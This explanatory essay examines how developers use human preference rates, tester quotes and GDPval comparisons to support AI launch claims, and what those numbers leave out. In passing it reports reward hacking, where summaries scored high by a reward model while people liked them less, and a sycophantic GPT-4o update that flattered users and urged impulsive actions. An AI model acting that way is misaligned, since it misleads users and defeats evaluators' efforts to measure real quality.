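# Human preference comparisons and tester reports as evidence of AI model quality

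## What it means to say that people prefer a model

AI developers often support a new release by citing the judgement of people who compared it with an older model. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported blinded comparisons with its "Opus-class" models, the tier below, as evidence that the new model is good at science. In these comparisons, "our scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses ~80% of the time". A hypothesis here is a proposed explanation of how something in a cell works, such as what a particular protein does.

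Claims that people prefer a model rest on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. A model's preference rate, or win rate, is the share of comparisons it wins. A comparison is blinded when the person doesn't know which model produced which output. Any preference rate depends on five choices, and Anthropic's sentence includes some of them.

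| Part of the claim | What it is | In the Mythos 5 case |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | The people who judge outputs under a set procedure | The company's own scientists, number not given |
| Baseline | The model or human work on the other side | "Opus-class models", versions not given |
| Requests | The problems that both models had to answer | Molecular biology, no further detail |
| Question | What the raters had to decide | "Preferred", exact wording not given |
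| Count | How many comparisons lie behind the percentage, and what happened to ties | Not given |

Eight wins out of ten and 800 out of 1,000 are both 80%, but chance could more easily explain the first. The meaning of the result also depends on the baseline and the question people were asked.

A preference rate is always relative to its baseline, so a model can be preferred to its predecessor four times out of five and still be a poor source of ideas by an expert's standards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, also covers expert testing of whether Mythos 5 could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded from the chemistry tests that the model "did not perform well at ideation and exploratory tasks", and the biology testers also found its ideation weak. These experts set different tasks and mostly used an earlier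 snapshot of the model, so their findings do not refute the 80% preference rate.

The question "which hypothesis do you prefer?" can mean several things to a scientist. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scientists' ratings of hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in their own recent preprints. Each scientist rated novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue the idea. The 25,139 usable sets of ratings came from 5,259 scientists. Willingness to pursue an idea was associated more than twice as strongly with its rated probability as with its rated novelty (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.12). Scientists were also keener on hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more feasible and more probable but less novel. More highly cited scientists were less willing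 to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them as any less novel, feasible or probable.

A biologist may prefer one hypothesis to another because it seems more original, safer, or more familiar. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's hypotheses as "novel" and "compelling", but a preference alone doesn't show which of those two qualities led to the choice. In Bao and colleagues' data, the familiar idea often had the advantage.

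### Three kinds of evidence

The launch post for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 contains two kinds of evidence besides the preference rate, and each can mislead in a different way.

A tester is a person or company that uses a model before release and reports on it freely. The resulting account, with or without figures, is a tester report. According to a post by Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 carried out a migration across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The post describes the customer comments it includes as "a selection". Stripe's account covers a real job at full size, which a percentage does not, but it follows no set procedure. The post mentions no other model attempting the same migration and does not state how many testers had worse experiences.

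A third kind of evidence comes from comparisons that the developer chooses and runs itself. Fable 5 finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, where earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, it reached the final act three times more often than Claude Opus 4.8. This evidence is firmer than a preference in one respect, because whether a model finishes a game doesn't depend on anyone's taste. However, the developer chose the games, and a reader cannot tell what else it tried. The same doubt applies to some degree to preference rates and customers' comments, because the developer also decides which of those to publish.

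### Why developers ask people at all

Many requests have no answer key. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that about 46% of the requests OpenAI's customers sent to its models asked for open-ended writing, and another 11% for brainstorming. About 6% were classification tasks or questions about a supplied text, which are the sort of task a program can grade.

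Automatic scores can substitute for human judgement, but they can become unreliable as models improve. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared human ratings with ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with human raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from their weaker models, but only about 50% of pairs from their best model, which is no better than chance.

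Tests with an answer key have a different problem, called saturation. Once the leading models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show which is better. One biology test in Anthropic's system card measures how well models judge the reliability of sources. Mythos 5 scored 97.6% on it and the earlier Mythos Preview 96.5%, and Anthropic describes the two as on par. Pairwise comparisons don't saturate in this way, because two equally good models split the votes evenly however good they both are, and a better model can still win anywhere from just over 50% to 100% of the votes. But a preference rate doesn't measure absolute quality, so a rate of 80% could describe two excellent models or two bad ones.

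People's satisfaction also matters for its own sake, to users and to the companies that sell to them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when deciding what to reward in training: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and "do users like them".

### Four things called quality

Being liked is one of several items on OpenAI's list, and launch claims tend to blur them. An output can be good in at least four senses: people may like it at first sight, it may be correct, it may prove useful once somebody has done the work that depends on it, and it may be good for the user over time. A quick comparison directly measures only the first, and provides evidence about the other three only through what the rater was able to notice.

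Raters can sometimes tell a good deal about whether an output is correct. The summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment condensed Reddit posts into fewer than 48 tokens, or a few dozen words, and a rater could read the post and check whether the summary was faithful to it. Even so, preference and accuracy are different quantities. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred their 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model they had started from, 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Accuracy improved along with preference, but no one could have worked out how often the models made things up from the preference rate alone.

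A hypothesis about a protein is much harder to check by reading and has to be tested by experiment. Anthropic says that its scientists have tested several of Mythos 5's hypotheses this way, and that a laboratory working independently on the same problem corroborated one of them, a mechanism for a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. That corroboration is stronger evidence of correctness than the 80%, though it is only one case.

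For the successor model a few months later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports biology evidence that does not depend on human preferences. The company sent proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to two outside organisations, which tested whether they bound to their intended targets. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the proteins did, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical in the field.

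*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of the difference between liking an idea and benefiting from it. In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers had scored natural language processing research ideas from human researchers and an AI system, and had rated the AI ideas higher. For the follow-up, the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Each project took an average of 103 hours and ended in a short paper. New reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

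Before execution, the AI ideas scored 6.00 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas scored 4.83. After execution, the AI ideas' score fell to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, at 4.78. The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four measures used in both rounds, including novelty and excitement. Scores before execution were mostly weak predictors of scores after it, and the AI ideas rated more exciting before execution had a moderate tendency to do worse afterwards.

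The study shows that expert reviewers, even when judging blind, could not tell from a written idea what a hundred hours of work on it would reveal. Anthropic's scientists faced the same difficulty with Mythos 5's hypotheses, and blinding does not remove it. The study does not establish that the human ideas were better in the end, because the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. It is also weak evidence about the ideas of current models, since the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken.

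A quick comparison is even less able to show whether a model is good for its user over time. A user can prefer a flattering answer because it seems better in the moment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after a trial in which users had seemed to like it. The new version was sycophantic: it agreed with and flattered people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI found that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it within days.

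### From training signal to public vote

AI developers first used human comparisons to train models as much as to test them. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a system controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game and picked the better one, and the system learned from their choices. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. Raters preferred their small model's summaries to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Two papers in 2022 extended the approach to general assistants. Ouyang and colleagues, with a team of 40 contractors, found that raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Bai, Jones and colleagues did similar work at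 Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team cautioned that this figure might not represent performance on real tasks.

In their launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced a website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one will beat the other, and noted that Anthropic's paper had used the same system. Developers could now compete publicly on how often people preferred their models. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper on the project, the site's leaderboard became one of the most cited in the field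 within a year, and the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

### When the measure is also the target

This history affects how to read a preference rate today, because developers train models to win comparisons and then cite the wins as evidence of quality.

The training works as follows in Stiennon and colleagues' version, which later work largely follows. Raters first make thousands of pairwise comparisons. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each output *y* for a request *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), such that differences in score predict the raters' choices:

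P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of about 1.4 predicts a win rate of 80%. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

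A reward model imitates raters' preferences imperfectly, and a model trained hard against it learns to exploit the errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of models against the same reward model, progressively weakening the penalty that limited how far training could go. Light training produced summaries that people liked more. Past a certain point, people liked the summaries less while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The reward model also favored longer summaries more than people did. When a rater had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

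Fresh human comparisons catch that sort of failure, which is a good reason to run them. They are much worse at catching a fault that the raters share. If raters tend to favour a confident tone, training will make the model sound confident, and a new round of comparisons will record the result as an improvement. Ouyang and colleagues tested their model on raters who had supplied no training data, and these raters preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This rules out a model fitted only to the quirks of particular individuals, but not one fitted to the habits of raters in general. The paper acknowledges that the procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, rather than with "human values" at large.

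OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of feedback to train and to test its flattering GPT-4o update. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that training rewards. Before the full release, it ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares how they respond, and looked at these clicks among other things. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response.

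Anthropic also still pays crowd workers for what its system card calls "preference selection" to improve its models. The company does not say whether its biologists' choices were ever used in training. If they were not, the 80% figure is less circular than the evidence for GPT-4o, because the people who judged the hypotheses were not the people whose choices had shaped the model. But the biologists were still judging what they read, and training on readers' choices can change how persuasively a model writes a hypothesis without changing whether the hypothesis is true.

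## What launch announcements report and what they leave out

Readers can allow for these effects only if they know who did the judging and how. In their 2025 and 2026 launch announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic varied widely in how much of this they disclosed. Some claims include a percentage, a named baseline and a rough number of requests, while others are only an adjective from unnamed testers.

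OpenAI has often published preference percentages in its launch announcements. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% or 57.0% of queries, depending on the type. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that outside experts preferred GPT-5 pro, the version for the hardest problems, to GPT-5 thinking 67.8% of the time. It also reports that on an internal test of professional work, GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that human raters preferred GPT-5.4's slide presentations to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time.

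Anthropic has relied more on what testers told it. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the company's own staff said the model just "gets it". At the launch of Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that early customers found the model "much more agentic" than its predecessors, meaning better at completing long tasks by itself. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* includes percentages that customers calculated on their own tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who had several Claude models build a game. The next announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), reports that early testers called the model a better partner for collaboration, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says those models communicate more clearly.

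Some launch announcements report no human preference rate. The main text and results tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cover about forty benchmarks but don't include one. OpenAI quotes customers there instead, including Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

The table lists ten of these claims. "Not stated" means the developer does not give the detail in the passage that makes the claim.

| Announcement and claim | Baseline | Who judged | Blinded? | Number of judgements | Source of requests | Uncertainty |
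|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5: preferred on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries | GPT-4o | "Human testers" | Not stated | Not stated | Three types of query | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 pro: preferred 67.8% of the time | GPT-5 thinking | Outside experts | Not stated | "Over 1000" prompts | "Real-world reasoning prompts" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5: as good as or better than experts in about half of cases | Human experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Internal test, over 40 occupations | Not stated |
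| OpenAI, GPT-5.4: presentations preferred 68.0% of the time | GPT-5.2 | Human raters | Not stated | Not stated | A set of presentation prompts | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: much better at complex legal tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harvey | Not stated | Not stated | Harvey's early trials | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5: "much more agentic" | Its predecessors | Early customers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
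| Anthropic, Opus 5: 8% better | Opus 4.8 | Box, a document storage company | Not stated | Not stated | Box's business document tasks | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5: built the best game | "Several Claude models" | One tester | Not stated | One prompt | The tester | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5.5: a better partner for collaboration | Sonnet 5 | Early testers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
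| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2: communicate more clearly | Past Fable and Mythos models | Testers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Developers sometimes disclose that comparisons were blinded, as Anthropic did for its comparisons of Mythos 5's hypotheses. They disclose the number of judgements less often. The decimal places in OpenAI's percentages don't show that the sample was large, since 17 wins out of 25 would also give 68.0%.

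GPT-4.5's three figures are hard to compare with each other because the query counts are missing. The gap between 56.8% and 63.2% could easily be due to chance if there were 100 queries of each type, but that would be very unlikely if there were 2,000 of each.

Even so, a breakdown by type of query is useful. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, an online summary of the release, lists preference rates of 56.8% for creative queries, 63.2% for professional queries and 57.0% for everyday queries. OpenAI wrote that the model "excels at helping with writing and design", but its preference rate was only 6.8 points above 50% on creative queries, compared with 13.2 points on professional ones. Readers could not have noticed this mismatch from a single overall percentage.

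Developers disclose the baseline more readily than other details of a comparison, but their choice of baseline can make a model look better. Lovable, whose customers build apps by describing them, told Anthropic that Opus 5 was "up 22% over Opus 4.7" on its hardest coding tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 by then, and several other customers quoted about Opus 5 compared it with 4.8.

Percentages from customers can also leave it unclear whether an improvement is relative or in percentage points. If Opus 4.8 had completed half of Box's tasks, an 8% improvement could mean a completion rate of 54% or 58%. Another customer avoided the ambiguity by reporting accuracy "9 percentage points higher" than Opus 4.8's.

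OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with human experts counts ties in the model's favour, because it reports how often the model was "comparable to or better than" the experts. Suppose the model won 20% of the comparisons, tied 30% and lost 50%. It would have matched or beaten the experts in half the comparisons, so OpenAI's sentence would be true, even though the experts had won two and a half times as often as the model.

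Another comparison in the Opus 5.5 announcement includes a success count for only one of the two models. Anthropic asked Opus 5.5 to cut loading times across every page of a web app, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports only that the improvements were smaller and changed how the app behaved, so readers cannot tell how often Opus 5 succeeded.

### The GPT-5 pro claim, line by line

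OpenAI's claim for GPT-5 pro is the best documented of the ten, and it supports some firm conclusions.

OpenAI says that "external experts preferred GPT‑5 pro over 'GPT‑5 thinking'". The GPT-5 system card describes GPT-5 pro as GPT-5 thinking with a setting that uses parallel computation while the model works on an answer, so the experts were comparing the same model with and without extra computation. Their preference is evidence that the extra computation improved the answers, but not that OpenAI's models had improved since the previous generation. A subscriber who wanted to know whether GPT-5 pro was better than o3-pro, the older model it replaced, would need a comparison of those two.

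The evaluation used "over 1000" prompts. If each prompt received one independent judgement, chance would typically move the result by no more than about three percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 67.8%. But OpenAI does not say how many experts took part. If ten people had each judged a hundred prompts, the result would depend heavily on their individual tastes.

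OpenAI describes the prompts as "economically valuable, real-world reasoning prompts", without saying who wrote or selected them. Extra computation should help most on reasoning problems, so the preference rate could be much closer to 50% for someone who mainly wants help with routine emails.

The treatment of ties changes what 67.8% means. Take exactly 1,000 comparisons:

- If the experts had to pick a winner each time, GPT-5 pro won 678 and lost 322.
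- If they called 200 comparisons ties and OpenAI left those out, it won about 542 and lost about 258.
- If OpenAI counted each of the 200 ties as half a win for each side, it won 578 and lost 222.

GPT-5 pro is ahead in every case, but a fifth of the answers were equally good, which might matter to a customer deciding whether to pay for it.

OpenAI adds that GPT-5 pro "made 22% fewer major errors". This bears on correctness as well as taste, but OpenAI doesn't give the original error rate, so readers can't tell how much of GPT-5 pro's lead came from accuracy. Suppose the experts counted the errors in the same 1,000 pairs of answers. If GPT-5 thinking made 50 major errors, GPT-5 pro made 39. A difference of 11 errors cannot explain why GPT-5 pro won 178 more comparisons than an even split would give it, so the experts must mostly have been responding to something else, such as more thorough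 answers. If GPT-5 thinking made 500 major errors, GPT-5 pro made 390, and accuracy could account for much of its lead.

Finally, the experts rated GPT-5 pro's answers as "relevant, useful, and comprehensive". OpenAI doesn't say how the experts rated the other model's answers, and they may have described those the same way.

### The Fable 5.2 claim, line by line

Anthropic makes its claim about communication in one sentence, where it reports that unnamed testers found the two new models "communicate more clearly" than earlier ones in the same line.

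A reader learns from the word "testers" that more than one person held this view. They might be Anthropic's staff, paying customers or both, and the sentence would be true whether most testers agreed or only a few did.

"Communicate more clearly" could mean shorter answers, less jargon, or better progress reports during a long task. Each would matter to different users, and a developer would need a different test for each.

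The baseline is "past Fable and Mythos models", which includes both the 5 and 5.1 versions. Anthropic is more specific in the next sentence, where it says the new models generate output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions.

A reader can reasonably infer that some people noticed an improvement and that Anthropic thought it worth mentioning. The sentence doesn't indicate how large the improvement was or how Fable 5.2 compares with models outside its own line. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends the model for very hard tasks but still edits his writing with Opus 5.5, which he finds "actively better there". He also notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on two benchmarks in which a judge assesses finished work. His experience doesn't contradict that of Anthropic's testers, who compared Fable 5.2 with older Fable and Mythos models.

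### What system cards add

System cards mainly report safety testing. The parts relevant to claims about human preferences and tester feedback supply few of the details that launch posts leave out.

The GPT-5 card explains what GPT-5 pro is, as described above. But OpenAI says the card focuses primarily on two other versions, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and puts evaluations of the others in an appendix. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, internal testers describe the model as "warm, intuitive, and natural". That is another favourable opinion, and it doesn't help readers interpret the 63.2%.

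In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concentrates on risks such as weapons development, hacking and misuse, and reports comparisons in which the new model did worse. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, and in one set of security tests it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Readers have more reason to trust the favourable results when Anthropic also reports unfavourable ones.

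System cards can also make mistakes easier to find. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 with a chart of its scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The data came from a simpler method than the one in the system card, and the chart understated the model's performance. Anthropic replaced the chart and explained the error in a note under the post. It could correct the chart because it had a written method to check it against, but nobody could correct the claim that Sonnet 5 is "much more agentic" in the same way.

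### Can outsiders check the claims?

Andreas Maier, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes the most direct criticism of these announcements. In *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026), he examines the launch page for Opus 5.5. He calls the page clear and specific and does not accuse Anthropic of dishonesty, but he objects that it answers "a question nobody outside the company is in a position to check".

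Maier's main evidence is a table of scores that Anthropic produced for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on nine benchmarks. Users of these models can choose an effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a problem and can change its score considerably. According to Maier, Anthropic states that it ran its tests at maximum effort but doesn't specify the level for Opus 5. If Opus 5 ran at a lower level, part of the apparent improvement would come from the difference in effort.

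He is particularly struck by the rise from 29.0% to 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work at the command line. He argues that either an incremental release doubled the model's ability or Anthropic tested the older model under conditions that didn't suit it.

Other published scores weaken that suspicion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement lists Opus 5 at 30.0% on the same test, close to Anthropic's figure. This is only modest support, because OpenAI may have taken the number from elsewhere and also benefits if Opus 5 looks weak. Jumps of this size were also common on this test. In the same table, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 21.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, while OpenAI's own models went from 22.4% to 64.6%. A doubling between neighbouring versions is therefore little reason to suspect the older model's score.

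Outsiders measured Opus 5 when it came out, though Maier also describes Anthropic's table as the only public measurement of how good the model is today. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores on three sets of reasoning puzzles, with the effort level for each score. Maier could reply that scores from July don't show how the model was performing in October, and he worries more broadly that a company can change a hosted model's effort level without its customers noticing. But anyone willing to pay could test Opus 5 again, because Anthropic had not withdrawn it.

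His point about the effort level still holds, and Anthropic could settle it with one sentence. The same point applies to preference claims. OpenAI says it generated documents for the GPT-5.4 launch at the "xhigh" effort level, but doesn't specify whether that includes the GPT-5.2 documents used in the comparison.

Preference claims are harder to check than benchmark scores. An outsider can often rerun a benchmark, but nobody can repeat a preference study without the requests given to the models, the question raters were asked and some idea of who the raters were. Sometimes readers would need very little information to check a claim. The tester who ranked Opus 5.5 first used a single prompt, and if Anthropic had published it, readers could have built the same game with each model and judged the results themselves.

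### The case for saying less

One good reason for developers to leave details out is that much of the work testers describe is confidential. The customers quoted in the Opus 5 announcement used it on a trading firm's market data, financial models and non-disclosure agreements. They could hardly publish their requests without exposing their own code or their clients' documents.

Release cycles are also short, so a large study with expert raters might not finish before the next model arrives. By Maier's count, Anthropic released Opus 4.8 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 60 days after Opus 5. Outside evaluators also have little time. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 at only one effort level on its newest puzzles because of "the short testing window".

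The model can also change during testing. Anthropic says in *Behind the model launch* that early testers help determine which version it ships, and that not all of their feedback on Opus 4.6 was favourable. A percentage from an early round of testing might therefore describe a version that customers never receive.

These constraints explain why a study might be small or why its requests have to stay private, but not why a developer would omit the number of raters, the number of ties or whether the raters knew which model was which. Publishing those facts reveals nothing about a customer's business, and anyone who has calculated a preference rate already has the counts.

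A developer can also point to other evidence, whether its own or from outsiders. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored the model at 58 on an index of ten evaluations and ranked it first of 212 models in its class. Anthropic also gave early access to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. These evaluations are much stronger evidence of ability than one tester's game, but they concern different questions. METR (2026) mainly examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, which has little bearing on whether people enjoy working with the model.

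METR's summary is also a good example of brief disclosure. METR explains that it worked under an unpaid agreement, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to test its capabilities. It also says that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Readers can judge from these details how thorough and independent the evaluation was.

### The minimum facts

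A preference claim needs about as much detail as METR provides. At a minimum, a developer should state:

- **The models:** the exact version on each side, with its effort level and tools.
- **The raters:** how many there were, what they knew about the subject, and whether they worked for the developer or one of its customers.
- **Blinding:** whether the comparisons were blinded.
- **The question:** the exact wording that the raters answered.
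- **The requests:** how many there were, who chose them and how.
- **The result:** the numbers of wins, losses and ties, with a margin of error.
- **Other comparisons:** whether the developer ran any that it has not published.

An announcement can report all of this in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "Twenty outside chemists compared answers from models A and B, both at high effort, without knowing which was which. We drew 400 requests at random from questions the chemists had submitted, and asked which answer they would rather use in their work. They chose A 212 times and B 120 times, and called 68 ties. Excluding ties, A won 64% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval of 59% to 69% if we treat each comparison as independent. We ran no other preference comparisons for this release."

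## How a blinded comparison is run, and what changes when raters know the model

Even a developer that disclosed all of those facts would have made a series of decisions, many of which can move a preference rate by several points. GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI built in 2025, is a good example. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe it in *GDPval* in enough detail to follow a comparison from the first request to the final percentage.

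GDPval uses human work as its baseline. A professional completes a task, a model attempts the same task, and another professional from the same occupation decides which result is better without knowing which one the model produced.

### From a request to a percentage

The procedure starts with a sample of requests. OpenAI's team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on work they had actually done. The full set has 1,320 tasks, many with reference files, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The published results come from a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

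The mix of tasks helped decide which model came first. Of the models tested, GPT-5 did best when the product was plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other type of file. More than 80% of the products were PDFs, Excel files or other formats besides plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude came first overall, but a sample of mostly plain text could have put GPT-5 ahead.

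Next, the evaluator fixes each model's settings, such as its effort level, its tools and any standing instructions. These settings can change the result even when the model stays the same. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of general instructions, including one to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting, and its preference rate rose by five percentage points.

A model produces a different output each time, so the people running a comparison have to decide how many to generate and which ones the raters see. GDPval generated three outputs per task from each model for its main results. In a separate experiment, it generated four and had GPT-5 pick the best. Either approach is reasonable if both sides get the same treatment. If a developer compared the best of four attempts by its new model with a single attempt by the old one, it would partly be measuring the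 benefit of having four tries.

The evaluator then removes identifying marks. OpenAI's team took the models' names out of the file names but did not alter the style or content of the work. Putting everything into one plain format would have hidden the source better, but it would also have removed the layout of a slide deck, which is part of what a client pays for.

Raters may favour the answer on one side of the screen when they can't decide, so the evaluator randomises which model appears on the left. If a fifth of the pairs are too close to call and raters pick the left-hand answer in 60% of those, a model that always appeared on the left would gain two percentage points in win rate. Random placement removes this advantage on average, and showing every pair in both orders removes it more exactly but requires twice as many ratings.

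The instructions to raters determine what a win means. The GDPval experts judged each piece of work as a whole, and often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. If OpenAI had asked the experts only which piece of work had fewer errors, GPT-5 might have finished first.

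Raters also need to know whether they can call a tie. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is unusually helpful here, because its appendix gives GDPval results under three ways of counting:

| Way of counting | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| No ties | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |

OpenAI's headline table used the 70.9% figure, which counts wins or ties. Counting only clear wins, as the last row does, GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the professionals slightly less than half the time. Both figures are accurate, and the model won more often than it lost, since the professionals won the remaining 29.1%. The choice of row also changes how the models compare. GPT-5.2 Pro is 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on wins or ties and 10.2 points ahead on clear wins.

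Because raters disagree, evaluators usually collect several judgements of each output. In GDPval, three experts graded each of a model's three outputs for a task, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. To measure agreement, the team scored each verdict *H* as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is the average of

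1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so two experts who pick opposite winners score 0, and two who reach the same verdict score 1. The experts averaged 71%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who ignored the work and handed out verdicts at random, in the proportions GPT-5 received, would score about 53%. Professionals with years of experience in the same occupation often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better.

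How the evaluator combines these verdicts can also change the percentage. Suppose each expert independently prefers the model 60% of the time. Averaging all the verdicts gives 60%, but taking the majority verdict of each group of three experts gives about 65%.

Finally, the evaluator combines the results across tasks. Every occupation in the GDPval subset has five tasks, so a small occupation counts as much as one that employs millions of people. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, while in some other sectors every model did badly. Weighting the occupations by employment would therefore change the overall rate, even with the same judgements.

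### How far the scores have risen

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. OpenAI created the benchmark, so a competitor's model ranking first is some reassurance that the company had not designed it to favor its own models.

The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9% in December 2025, and OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 the following March. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's next two major launch posts do not include this measure. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead lists ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test that Artificial Analysis runs separately, and OpenAI gives no GDPval score at all for GPT-6 Astra.

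The models clearly improved, but the wins-or-ties figure exaggerates how steeply. That figure rose by 32.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Clear wins account for 14.3 of those points and ties for the other 17.8, as the share of ties went from about 3% to 21%. OpenAI does not explain the jump in ties. The newer model may have produced far more work that experts could not tell apart from a professional's, or the experts may have become more willing to call a tie. The figures that exclude ties avoid this problem, and they rose by 23.9 points.

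OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" effort level and GPT-5.2 at "heavy", which it describes as slightly lower. Some of the 12-point gain between them may therefore come from extra computation.

By April the test was also becoming less able to distinguish the best models, because its baseline is a fixed set of human work. Once a model wins or ties 85% of the time, experts disagree about many of its remaining losses. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured the model's work. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5, which may be a sign of the same problem. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

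### What GDPval leaves out

The team acknowledges that the tasks cover only 44 occupations and only work that a person can do on a computer. The tasks exclude work that depends on conversations with colleagues, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Each task comes with full instructions and allows one attempt, whereas in most jobs part of the work is finding out what the client wants. When the team cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, and it struggled to work out the missing context.

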